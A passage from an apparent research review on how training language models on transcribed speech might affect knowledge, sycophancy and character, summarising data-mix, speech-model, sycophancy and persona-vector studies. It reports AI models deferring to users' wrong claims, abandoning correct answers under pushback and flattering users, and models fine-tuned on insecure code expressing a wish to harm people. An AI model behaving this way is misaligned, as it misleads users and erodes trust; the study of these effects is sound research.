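A larger model trained on the best mix of formats for both tests averaged 53.4 percent on nine tests, compared with 51.6 percent for the original proportions. That mix also contained far more tutorials and academic writing, so the gain doesn't show that transcripts harmed the model. They may only have taken the place of more useful text.

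The DCLM filter doubled the share of transcripts, and the model trained on its selection scored 55.1 percent. The filter selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, which may be why so many transcripts pass. When Wettig and colleagues matched the filter's proportion of each format but picked the documents within each format at random, the results were considerably worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from which documents the filter chose. If that holds for transcripts too, choosing good ones may matter more than getting their share right.

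A different method reached nearly the opposite result on YouTube. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the shares without using any test scores. They first trained a small reference model, then a second small model whose mix changed as it learned. For each source i, the procedure calculates an excess loss:

excess loss(i) = average over tokens of (loss of the second model − loss of the reference model)

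A high excess loss means that the second model still predicts the source worse than a model of its size can. The procedure multiplies each source's weight by e raised to its excess loss, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the excess loss is 0.4 for subtitles and 0.1 for patents, the weight of subtitles relative to patents grows by about 35 percent (a factor of e^0.3) in one step. The final mix uses each source's average weight over the run. Sources that are very easy to predict, or so unpredictable that no small model does well on them, end up with little weight.

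Xie and colleagues used a small model to set the weight of each source in the Pile, an open collection of 22 sources. This raised YouTube subtitles from 0.42 to 5.02 percent of the mix and cut OpenSubtitles, which consists of film and television dialogue, from 1.24 to 0.47 percent. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mix scored 6.5 points higher on average across five question-answering and word-prediction tasks. But the share of general web text also rose, from 11 to 61 percent, and is a likelier cause of the gain than the subtitles. The weights changed a good deal when the researchers used a larger model to set them. The YouTube subtitles are also in many languages, and their weight may have risen partly because the small model still had to learn those languages.

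Xie's procedure is designed to make a model predict every source well, including subtitles, so predicting speech well is a goal in itself. Wettig's search gives weight to a format only as far as it raises two test scores. A developer who wants a model that handles conversation well has some reason to prefer Xie's goal, though neither study tested conversation.

The small share that Kandpal and colleagues gave YouTube in the Common Pile is weaker evidence than one might expect, because they probably didn't train a model on YouTube alone. They set the weights using single-source models, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens. The main text of the paper limits these tests to sources that the model would repeat fewer than four times, which requires at least 7 billion tokens, and YouTube had only 4.7 billion. However, an appendix describes the procedure as covering every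 source.

The team repeated most of its smaller sources because it assumed they were good, but it made exceptions for YouTube and the Project Gutenberg books, which were about the same size. The usual six passes would have made YouTube nearly 3 percent of the mix. The team publishes neither scores for individual sources nor its reason for this choice, so YouTube's weight is best read as an informed judgment that its transcripts were worth less than most of the collection.

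The judgment may have been too harsh. In a comparison of small models, one trained on the Common Pile mix scored 39.9 percent on HellaSwag and 29.6 percent on CommonsenseQA, while one trained on FineWeb, a filtered web crawl, scored 48.2 and 33.6 percent. The team suggests that the Common Pile model did worse on HellaSwag because its training data lacked personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. People talk about these subjects in many YouTube videos, and CommonsenseQA is the test on which spoken text helped in the register experiment. Nobody has checked whether a larger share of YouTube transcripts would have narrowed the gap.

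### Podcasts for specialists and speech to children

PodGPT, a 2025 project from Boston University, tested whether podcasts can teach a model a subject. Its developers transcribed more than 3,700 hours of science and medicine podcasts, about 42 million tokens, and continued training several open models on the text. The models' scores on medical and scientific questions rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average. This suggests that a model can learn from expert talk, or at least that such talk helps it use what it has already learned. But the gain is relative to the same models without the podcasts, and the same amount of written text on the same subjects might have raised scores as much or more.

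BabyLM is a yearly competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear while growing up. Much of its standard training set is transcribed speech, including speech to small children. People made most of the transcripts, so those transcripts don't contain speech recognition errors.

For *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), Feng, Goodman and Frank trained small models on 29 million words of speech to children and compared them with models trained on film subtitles, Wikipedia, invented dialogues and the BabyLM mix. Speech to children had no special advantage on tests of grammar and word meaning. Presenting the conversations in order of the child's age made no real difference either, but the order of utterances within a conversation did affect the results. If that is also true of larger models, transcripts that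 garble the order of overlapping turns would lose some of their value. Speech to toddlers is very different from a podcast, and 29 million words is less than a hundredth of the French broadcast collection.

### Models trained on sound

Developers of models that take in audio have used far more speech than anyone training a text model has disclosed, and several complain about its content. *MOSS-Speech* started with about 9 million hours of audio from the internet, of which roughly 4 million contained speech. To offset the low knowledge density of that speech, it added 142,000 hours of synthetic speech, about 4 percent of the total, made from web pages selected for their educational value.

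That is too little to give a model general knowledge, and the developers didn't rely on it for that. They started with an already trained text model and at first trained only the new parts that process sound. When they later trained the rest of the model, they mixed in educational text to keep it from losing that knowledge. As an example of such a loss, they cite SpiritLM, an earlier model whose accuracy on MMLU fell from 45.3 to 36.9 percent after its developers added speech.

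Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), a team led by Apple researchers, measured the effect of synthetic speech more carefully in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*. They began with more than 10 million hours of audio from the web, and found that it covered many important subjects poorly and that its transcripts contained invented text. They then made two synthetic collections. For one, they lightly rewrote web pages from sites rich in knowledge. For the other, they collected questions from such pages and had GPT-4o write the answers. They tested models with 3.8 billion parameters on spoken questions and on written MMLU questions.

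| Speech data | Spoken questions (average of three tests) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Web audio only | 40.7% | 64.1% |
| Web audio and knowledge-rich pages | 41.5% | 64.8% |
| Web audio and questions with answers | 47.9% | 66.2% |

The knowledge-rich pages added less than a point to the spoken score, which suggests that a shortage of facts is not the main weakness of natural speech. The questions and answers added over 7 points, and Udandarao and colleagues suspect they helped because their format matched the test. Nearly all of that gain came from one of the three tests, where accuracy rose from 47.3 to 66.3 percent. When the team used both synthetic collections together, the average was only about 42 percent. The result is therefore fragile, but it suggests that the form of training text can matter as much as the number of facts in it.

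These models are an imperfect guide to what transcripts would do to a text model. Almost all of them start from a model already trained on trillions of tokens of writing, and their later training includes more text. In the Apple experiments, 60 percent of that later mix was text only. What such a model has learned comes mostly from written sources.

They also have to learn to predict sound, including voices, pauses and background noise, and this competes with learning from the words. When Udandarao's team trained its model to predict only the text instead of both text and audio, the model's average score on spoken questions rose from 42.4 to 51.8 percent. A drop like SpiritLM's may therefore come from having to handle sound, so it is weak evidence that the content of speech makes a model less knowledgeable.

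*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) decoded into words the intermediate layers of models trained on sequences that switch between audio and text, and found that the models partly transcribe the audio without being instructed to. The effect was strongest in models that had first trained on text and weak in those trained from scratch. The models that trained on text first seem to connect speech to the written language they have already learned. They might then learn some of the same things from a recording as a text model would from the transcript, but they would process the recording in ways they learned from written prose.

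### Do transcripts add knowledge or only fluency?

Developers disagree about what transcripts are good for. Some think speech adds little knowledge and mainly teaches a model how people talk. The design of *MOSS-Speech*, which leaves knowledge to the text model, reflects this view, and the low share of transcripts in Wettig's best mixes supports it. Others think recordings contain information that nobody has written down. Pelloin's team hoped that transcripts would bring new topics as well as a spoken style, and PodGPT is based on the idea that experts say useful things on podcasts.

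The register experiment supports a limited version of the first view. For small English models judged by common tests, a token of interview or speech helps less than a token of good explanatory prose. But models trained on a mix that was one seventh spoken text did about as well as models trained on the same mix without it, so a developer who wants speech for other reasons need not expect a large loss of general ability.

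The results don't establish that speech contains little knowledge, because the tests cover school science, everyday physics and academic subjects, which the web covers thoroughly. They would miss what a plumber explains in a video about an old boiler, or what villagers remember about a flood. A fair test would use questions whose answers occur only in recordings, and would compare a model trained on the transcripts with one trained on the same amount of additional web text. The case for such knowledge should be strongest in languages with little writing, but the experiments above that isolate transcribed speech used English or French.

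The claim about fluency seems plausible but has even less support. The fine-tuning study described earlier, in which models learned to produce backchannels from transcripts, is consistent with it, but the pretraining experiments hardly tested it. None of the nine register tests involves holding a conversation, and the French models can't hold one. The parsing result came closest to a measured gain in handling speech, but that gain mostly disappeared once the text-trained model was given periods.

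### What the experiments left out

None of these studies measured sycophancy. To do so, a researcher would have to give a model trained on transcripts and one trained on web text the same mistaken opinion from a user, and count how often each agreed. The studies also didn't test whether the models judge speakers of different dialects differently, take on a different character when the prompt leaves it open, or answer moral and political questions differently. The study of coronavirus news described earlier did compare opinions after training on broadcasts and articles, but it used only professional news and an early model.

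The scores can't substitute for these missing measurements, because two models can both get 46 percent on a set of science and common-sense questions even if only one of them flatters its users. Most of the models trained only on transcribed text were also base models or models that only analyze text, so they provide no evidence of how post-training would change whatever they learned from speech.

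Cost only partly explains this gap. Each model in the register experiment took about 84 hours to train on a supercomputer available to universities, or roughly 10,750 GPU-hours. A matched pair of that size would cost twice as much as one model, which a well-funded academic group could afford. But models that small answer questions about values unreliably, and a pair large enough to become useful assistants would cost far more.

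## Whether more conversation would make models more sycophantic

Training on transcripts could plausibly make a model give in to mistaken users more often. People in conversation agree more readily than they disagree, and a transcript without speaker labels can make a listener's "yeah" look like confirmation of what came before it. A base model trained on a lot of such text might tend to follow a claim with agreement, and post-training could preserve or strengthen this tendency. The finished assistant would then be more sycophantic, meaning more likely to affirm a user's views, self-image or objections when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else.

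Training on more conversation would make models more sycophantic only if speech made the base model more agreeable and the difference survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. No study has tested the effect of speech on the base model, but several studies from 2026 measured sycophancy after each stage of training. They show how sycophantic base models are and how much the later stages change that.

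### Four kinds of sycophancy

A model that would otherwise say "Canberra" may defer to a claim in the prompt and say "Sydney" when a user writes, "I think it's Sydney. What's the capital of Australia?" A model can also answer "Canberra" and then drop the answer when the user objects, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

The other two kinds don't need a factual question. A model mirrors opinions if it sides with users on contested matters such as politics or philosophy, whichever side they are on. It protects a user's self-image if, for example, the user admits to reading a partner's messages and the model offers comfort but no criticism. A model can show some of these behaviors without the others, and they appear at different stages of training.

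### Scores after each stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models whose developers released a version after each training stage: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion), and Tülu 3 (8 billion), which starts from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

The researchers used three tests. In the rebuttal test, a model answers questions about mathematics and medicine, and a user then argues for a particular wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented journal article. The score is the share of attempts that turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views and then ask which side the model takes, so a score of 50 percent is neutral. The self-image test uses requests for advice, many from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Another model judges whether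 each reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's view of the situation.

| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Rebuttals | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
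| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Self-image | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Self-image | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 percent of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. It played a small part in these models' sycophancy, although researchers have usually blamed it for the behavior.

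The 92 percent figure includes any sycophancy the base model already had, so it doesn't measure what fine-tuning added. The figure is also lower on the opinion test if we count from 50, the score a neutral model would get: Tülu 3 had then acquired 83 percent of its lean towards the user before preference training began.

The behaviors measured by the three tests also appear at different points in training. Protection of the user's self-image rose by 27 to 35 points during supervised fine-tuning, whereas the base models already sided with the user's opinion about 72 percent of the time. But a base model that reads someone's biography and then the word "Answer:" may be continuing as that person, which would inflate the score even if the model isn't sycophantic.

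The base models gave in to rebuttals most often on average, but the change after supervised fine-tuning differed by subject. The fine-tuned models gave in less often on mathematics (28 to 47 percent, down from 55 to 77) and more often on medicine (80 to 87 percent, up from 61 to 84).

The self-image scores combine habits that also appear at different stages of training. On general advice questions, the base models accepted the user's framing in 91 to 94 percent of their coherent replies, compared with 63 percent for people who answered the same questions. The base models offered comfort in 37 to 47 percent of coherent replies, compared with 19 percent for people, and supervised fine-tuning raised the models' rate to between 65 and 84 percent. The base models' figures are rough because fewer than half of their replies were coherent enough to count.

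Preference training may still have an indirect role. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. A small model that learns to imitate their answers could pick up their sycophancy, whatever its pretraining text contained.

### Which training text resembles agreement

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training text that might teach agreement. They gave each finished model 450 questions that came with a user's opinion and recorded its internal activity for an answer that agreed with the user and for one that didn't. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, which is a list of numbers describing how the model's internal state changes when it agrees. They then scored each training example x:

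s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

Here a(x) is the model's average internal state while it reads the example, μ is the average of that state over all the sampled training text, and v is the direction of agreement, scaled to length 1. A positive score means the example produces a state more like agreement than the average example does.

To check that the direction was related to sycophancy, the team added it to the models' internal activity while the models answered 20 leading questions. A judge's sycophancy rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. It rose only from 27 to 28 for Olmo 3, so the scores for that model are less trustworthy. Scores in the table can be compared only within a column.

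| Text | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.025 | 0.052 | 0.014 |
| Preference training | 0.025 | 0.066 | 0.001 |
| Replies by people on Reddit | −0.114 | −0.155 | −0.142 |

Pretraining text scored lowest of the three training stages. Llama 3.1's pretraining text isn't public, so the Tülu 3 figure comes from similar public text. For every model, the four highest-scoring collections came from supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues noticed that the top collections tended to be subjective, with warm words such as "glad" and "fun", and often described named people. The lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual.

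Everyday talk is also subjective and often warm, and it is full of names. If those qualities make a model more likely to agree, training on transcripts should have a stronger effect than training on the encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and web pages in the pretraining sample. But the study didn't score any collection of transcripts, and some of its other results suggest the opposite.

For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the highest-scoring collection is a set of school mathematics problems. In one, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. The direction ranks these problems above real requests for approval, so it may be responding more to names and cheerful wording than to flattery. With SmolLM3, two collections of everyday chat scored 0.024 and 0.033, close to the average for fine-tuning data. Reddit replies, the study's closest match to spontaneous talk between people,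 scored below even the pretraining text.

Format accounts for part of these differences, because the models read pretraining text as plain documents and the rest as exchanges with an assistant. Yang and colleagues also warn that human and machine styles differ in ways that shift the scores. A high score doesn't prove that a text would make a model sycophantic, since showing that would require training a model on it.

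### Claims before the answer and objections after it

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguished between deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection. They tested 13 versions of models from five lineages, including OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer, with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B."

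A model can change its answer because the suggestion had a strong effect or because it was never sure in the first place. To tell these apart, Yao and colleagues define a gap and a push:

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

A model's answer flips when the suggested answer becomes the most likely one, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 60 percent and the suggested answer, B, 20 percent. The gap in log probability is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the suggestion changes the probabilities to 35 and 45 percent, the gap becomes −0.25, so the push is 1.35 and the answer flips. A more confident model might start at 95 and 1 percent, a gap of 4.55. The same push would leave C about 25 times as likely as B, so a test that counts changed answers would score this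 model as less sycophantic even though the suggestion affected it just as much.

Post-training made the models more confident. The typical lead of their first choice over their second grew by a factor of 2 to 20, mostly without a matching gain in accuracy. Models can therefore change their answers less often even when the user's claim influences them as much as before, or more.

Every base model deferred to claims, and how much depended on who made them. A professor's answer moved the models more than the answer of a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and the user's own insistence moved them more than the professor's answer did. Yao and colleagues chose ten such comparisons and found that the direction was the same in the base model and its post-trained version in 196 of 200 cases. This kind of sycophancy evidently begins in pretraining, though post-training often made it several times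 larger.

Part of the effect comes from mentioning an answer, not from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no opinion about whether B is correct, yet it produced between half and all of the push of the professor's statement. In the base models, a professor's or the user's opinion typically added about one unit of push beyond this, multiplying the odds of the suggested answer by roughly 2.7.

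The tendency to give in to objections, by contrast, appeared mostly after pretraining. After the model had answered, the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without offering a reason or another answer. Yao and colleagues divided the questions into fifths by how firmly the model held its correct answer. The three base models they could test gave up at most 20 percent of their answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the firmest fifth. The finished models gave up more than half in the least firm fifth and between 6 and 52 percent in the firmest. The tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

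Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. Post-trained models switched to B in 61 to 100 percent of cases when the user replied to their answer with "I think the answer is B", but in only 12 to 52 percent when the same sentence came before the question. Most models changed high-confidence answers almost as readily as low-confidence ones, so the user's disagreement seems to have influenced them more than their own evidence did.

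These distinctions largely explain why Yang's base models look so sycophantic and Yao's so steadfast. Every rebuttal in Yang's test names a wrong answer, and half of them appear before the question, as claims in the prompt. Yang's score also counts changed answers, which are more common in base models because their answers are less stable. The two tests give similar results where they are most alike. The Llama 3.1 base model gave in to 59 percent of Yang's rebuttals and to about half of Yao's replies that named an alternative.

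Other studies disagree for similar reasons. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* that base models generally gave in much less than post-trained ones. Their cues included casual hints, wrongly labeled examples and a fake earlier answer from the assistant, and these may not all work in the same way. Yao and colleagues also note that Ethan Perez and colleagues found opinion mirroring in large pretrained models in 2022, while the blogger nostalgebraist found little or none in OpenAI's base models a year later. A claim about whether base models are sycophantic therefore means little unless it specifies the test.

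### When yielding appears during pretraining

Tests on finished base models can't show when in pretraining a habit arose, so Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 model lineages through 741 saved versions, 504 of them from pretraining. They used 240 short moral accounts, including one from someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user disagree or make a neutral remark.

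Their measure of giving way is the rise in the chance of a changed verdict compared with the neutral remark:

capitulation = P(change | user disagrees) − P(change | neutral remark)

The subtraction matters because models often change their verdicts for no apparent reason, which would otherwise look like sycophancy. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 dropped the verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark.

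Olmo 3's capitulation then rose abruptly, from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. This happened at the start of mid-training, a late part of pretraining with a smaller, more selective data mix, when the developers added text containing instructions. Capitulation to bare challenges such as "Are you sure?" rose about 2,000 steps later.

This result is the closest available evidence that a change in the data mix before post-training can make a model give in more easily, but it shows only that the two changes coincided. Text built around instructions also teaches compliance much more directly than a conversation in which two friends agree about a film, because one party usually does what the other asks. Other models showed different patterns. Apertus, an open model of 8 billion parameters, also had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix, but its capitulation stayed low until supervised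 fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon already gave in readily at the earliest version the researchers could test.

Huang and Cai found that many base models gave in when challenged, while the base models Yao tested mostly kept their answers. One likely reason is that Yao counted only correct answers that the model had chosen itself. Huang and Cai assigned the verdict, so a model that gave in might have been abandoning a verdict to which it had never assigned much probability.

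Post-training raised average capitulation in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11. If a speech-trained and a web-trained base model differed by that much, the difference could survive if both went through the same post-training, but a different choice of post-training could easily cancel it.

The questions on which a model gave in changed much more than the average did. Huang and Cai used earlier versions of each finished model to predict which questions it would give in on, after allowing for verdicts that changed without pressure. Knowing how the base model responded to pressure removed only about 3 percent of the remaining error in the median lineage. In six finished models they compared closely, knowing how the version from just after preference training responded removed 85 to 98 percent of the error for stated opinions.

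Five versions of Olmo 3 went from the base model to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. For these, predicting from the base model removed 33 to 94 percent of the error across all the kinds of pressure. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to erase much of what a model inherits from its base model. If speech taught a base model to give in on medical questions but not on history, for example, that pattern would probably not last through ordinary post-training.

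### How preference training multiplies the odds

Even a small difference in the base model might matter if preference training enlarged it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of preference training, developers train the language model to earn high scores from a reward model without moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

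where π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Now divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that don't. Let p be the starting probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the others, both weighted by the starting probabilities. The new probability of agreeing is p·m₁/Z and that of not agreeing is (1 − p)·m₀/Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z:

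new odds of agreeing = p/(1 − p) × m₁/m₀

The training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by m₁/m₀. With a factor of 3, a model that initially agrees 50 percent of the time goes from odds of 1 to 3, or 75 percent. One that initially agrees 60 percent of the time goes from odds of 1.5 to 4.5, or 82 percent. If correcting the user earns more reward than agreeing, the factor is below 1 and both rates fall.

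| Starting rate of agreement | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 4% |
| 20% | 43% | 8% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 60% | 82% | 33% |

If preference training multiplies both models' odds of agreeing by the same factor, the more agreeable model stays more agreeable and the ratio between their odds doesn't change. The difference in percentage points can grow or shrink. If the odds triple, a 10-point difference shrinks to 7 points for models that start at 50 and 60 percent, and grows to 18 points for models that start at 10 and 20 percent. At that factor, small differences grow only if agreement starts below about 37 percent. Preference training can therefore make both models agree more often without increasing the difference caused by training on speech.

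This assumes that both models are trained with the same reward and the same β, that training reaches the ideal result, and that answers agreeing with the user earn the same average reward in both models. Training on speech could make the last assumption false by changing how a model words its agreement. Developers also commonly build the reward model from a language model, and one trained on speech might score agreement differently.

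The most doubtful assumption is that the starting model, π₀, still reflects the difference in pretraining data. In ordinary post-training, π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, which may have already removed that difference. If the same fine-tuning examples bring base models that agree 50 and 60 percent of the time to a common rate of 55 percent, tripling the odds of agreement takes both to 79 percent, and the effect of the speech is gone. If fine-tuning changes agreement only on the topics it covers, part of the difference could survive on other topics.

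Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general form of the same relation, in which the change in probability is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. The reward can therefore amplify agreement with a false claim very little if the model almost never agrees with it to begin with. They trace the factor to the people who compare answers, who may favor agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

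Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions that contained a user's mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The team then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. A model that had been through full RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its fine-tuned predecessor.

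So the factor is above 1 for some questions and below 1 for others, and the net effect depends on the mix of questions. That fits Yang's finding that preference training raised fewer than half of the scores. It also weakens the argument that a speech-trained model would necessarily become far more sycophantic, since the reward discouraged agreement on most of Shapira's questions.

### Peers, disputes and post-training data

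Agreement is often appropriate in everyday talk. Most of the conversations that linguists have studied are between friends and relatives, who know many of the same things and often agree because the other person is right. A model could learn from the phone calls that Kendrick and Torreira studied that people usually accept dinner invitations, but it would learn nothing about accepting false claims. Yao's comparisons also show that base models respond differently to different speakers, so they may not apply the habits of friends when writing as an assistant answering a stranger.

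Speakers usually repeat or explain what they said when a listener questions it, so conversation would give a model some training in holding its ground. A model trained on thousands of such exchanges might treat "Are you sure?" more as a request for clarification and less as a signal to back down. This is speculative, because those listeners are mostly asking what someone said or meant, while a user who objects is disputing whether it is true.

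Training on debates and hearings could make a base model less agreeable than training on polite conversation would, so the choice of recordings may matter more than the total amount of speech.

Human text in general is an unlikely source of some kinds of sycophancy, because people are much less indulgent than assistants. Yao and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues, who designed the self-image test, found that 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did on average. Text written by chatbots could therefore encourage sycophancy more than speech does, and spontaneous recordings contain little of that text. But the people in that comparison were writing to strangers online. People talking with friends have more reason to be tactful, so transcripts of private conversation might well be more indulgent than what those people wrote but less indulgent than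 what the models wrote.

The most serious objection is that post-training data may overwhelm whatever the base model learned from speech. Yang's fine-tuning stages moved the self-image scores by about 30 points in models with quite different pretraining mixes. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) offers further evidence from the preference stage. It used Olmo 3's post-training recipe with preference data from various pairs of "teacher" models. The rate of sycophantic agreement in the model trained on two teachers' answers correlated strongly with the ratio between the teachers' own rates.

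No individual example in that data was openly sycophantic. The signal was spread across so many examples that filtering couldn't remove it without discarding a large part of the dataset. A developer who used different teachers for a web-trained model and a speech-trained model could easily mistake the teachers' influence for an effect of speech.

### The kinds that speech could change

Of the forms of sycophancy, deference to a claim in the prompt is the most likely to change with training on transcribed speech. It is present in every base model that Yao tested, and its main features survive post-training. If transcripts often show a casual "I think it's B" followed by assent, training on them could make a model more likely to defer to such remarks. It could also change how much weight a model gives to a friend's claim compared with an expert's. How much a finished assistant defers would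 still depend heavily on its post-training.

Speech could also affect opinion mirroring in a base model, but there is less room for a lasting difference. After supervised fine-tuning, Yang's three models sided with the user 80 to 92 percent of the time, but the finished models all did so 92 to 94 percent of the time. There is also little room for speech to increase acceptance of the user's framing, since the base models already accept it in over 90 percent of their coherent replies to general advice questions. More speech might lower that figure if it included many people questioning each other's account of events.

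Comforting the user and avoiding direct advice depend much more on supervised fine-tuning. Training on tactful conversation might make both more common in a base model, but fine-tuning on examples written by an indulgent assistant would probably have a larger effect. Abandoning an answer because the user objects without giving a reason is the behavior least likely to come from speech. Base models mostly keep their own answers when this happens, and post-training adds most of the habit.

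Training on transcripts could also make a model change its answers more often without making it more deferential. Errors in names and terms, and fewer facts per token, might leave the model less certain of what it knows, so the same pushback from a user would flip more of its answers. A fair comparison of speech-trained and web-trained models would therefore measure how far pushback shifts each model's confidence on questions where both start out equally confident in the correct answer.

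## Effects on a model's character and on alignment training

Sycophancy is one of many traits that an assistant could pick up from recorded speech. The speakers might also influence its warmth, humor and honesty. Whether they do depends on how a model forms a single character from text by millions of people, and on how much alignment training can change that character. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to give a model the values its developers want.

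### Many characters and one assistant

A nervous witness and a boastful salesman answer the same question differently, so a model can better predict the next line of an interview if it infers the speaker's traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that base models learn in this way to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then draws out and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

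The idea predates its name, and Marks and colleagues at Anthropic credit several earlier writers for it, including one who goes by janus and described language models as simulators in 2022. On that view, a base model has no character of its own and will play anyone it has learned to imitate.

The account explains why models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who hides flaws in a stranger's code is probably malicious, so the examples make a malicious Assistant more likely. When the prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same examples are no longer evidence of malice, and the models don't begin to express a desire to harm people.

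Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the account covers. At one extreme, the model is like a neutral operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. At the other, the model is an alien agent that has its own goals and only plays the Assistant. In between, post-training might teach the model a simple way of switching between characters.

One of their experiments is evidence against the strictest version of the account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless dice problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model completed the message with the result that led to the dice problem 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. Its base model showed little preference across many such messages. Post-training had therefore changed how the model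 writes the user's messages as well as the Assistant's.

Another objection concerns reinforcement learning on hard problems. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, one participant argues that this training rewards reasoning that is better than any person has written down, so it should strengthen new mechanisms at the expense of those that imitate people. Another replies that it also strengthens human traits such as diligence. Neither offers an experiment, but if the objection is right, human text of any kind will have less influence on character as models get more of this training.

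Some evidence suggests that post-training already makes models less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models matched human behavior better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations), but in the Qwen family they grew from one generation to the next.

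The persona account is also hard to refute, because it can explain even mistakes that no person would make, such as miscounting the letters in a short word. Marks and colleagues suggest, perhaps correctly, that in such cases the model is playing a human-like character badly.

### When persona directions form

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 saved versions of Olmo 3's base model. For each trait they wrote contrasting descriptions of a character, such as an Alex who intends to cause harm and a harmless Alex. They asked the model to continue situations such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet. Another model judged the results, and the researchers kept only coherent passages that showed the intended character. They then calculated

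v = h⁺ − h⁻

where h⁺ is the model's average internal activity while it writes as the first character and h⁻ is the average for the second. The difference, v, is the persona direction. To test it, they added it to the model's activity h while the model answered neutral prompts:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length, ‖v‖, leaves only its direction. The typical size of the model's activity is μ, and c sets the strength of the push as a fraction of μ. If the answers show more of the trait after the push, the direction represents something the model uses.

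Usable directions for character traits appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or roughly 12 billion tokens, which is about as much text as a million hours of speech would provide. Directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, although preference training weakened the effect of the evil and sycophantic ones. The evil direction reached full strength almost at once, while the humorous one still had barely any effect by the end of pretraining.

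The results were similar for Apertus, a multilingual model with a different data mix, although its earliest available version had already completed 1.4 percent of pretraining. Humor was easier to steer in Apertus, but directions for evil taken from much of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

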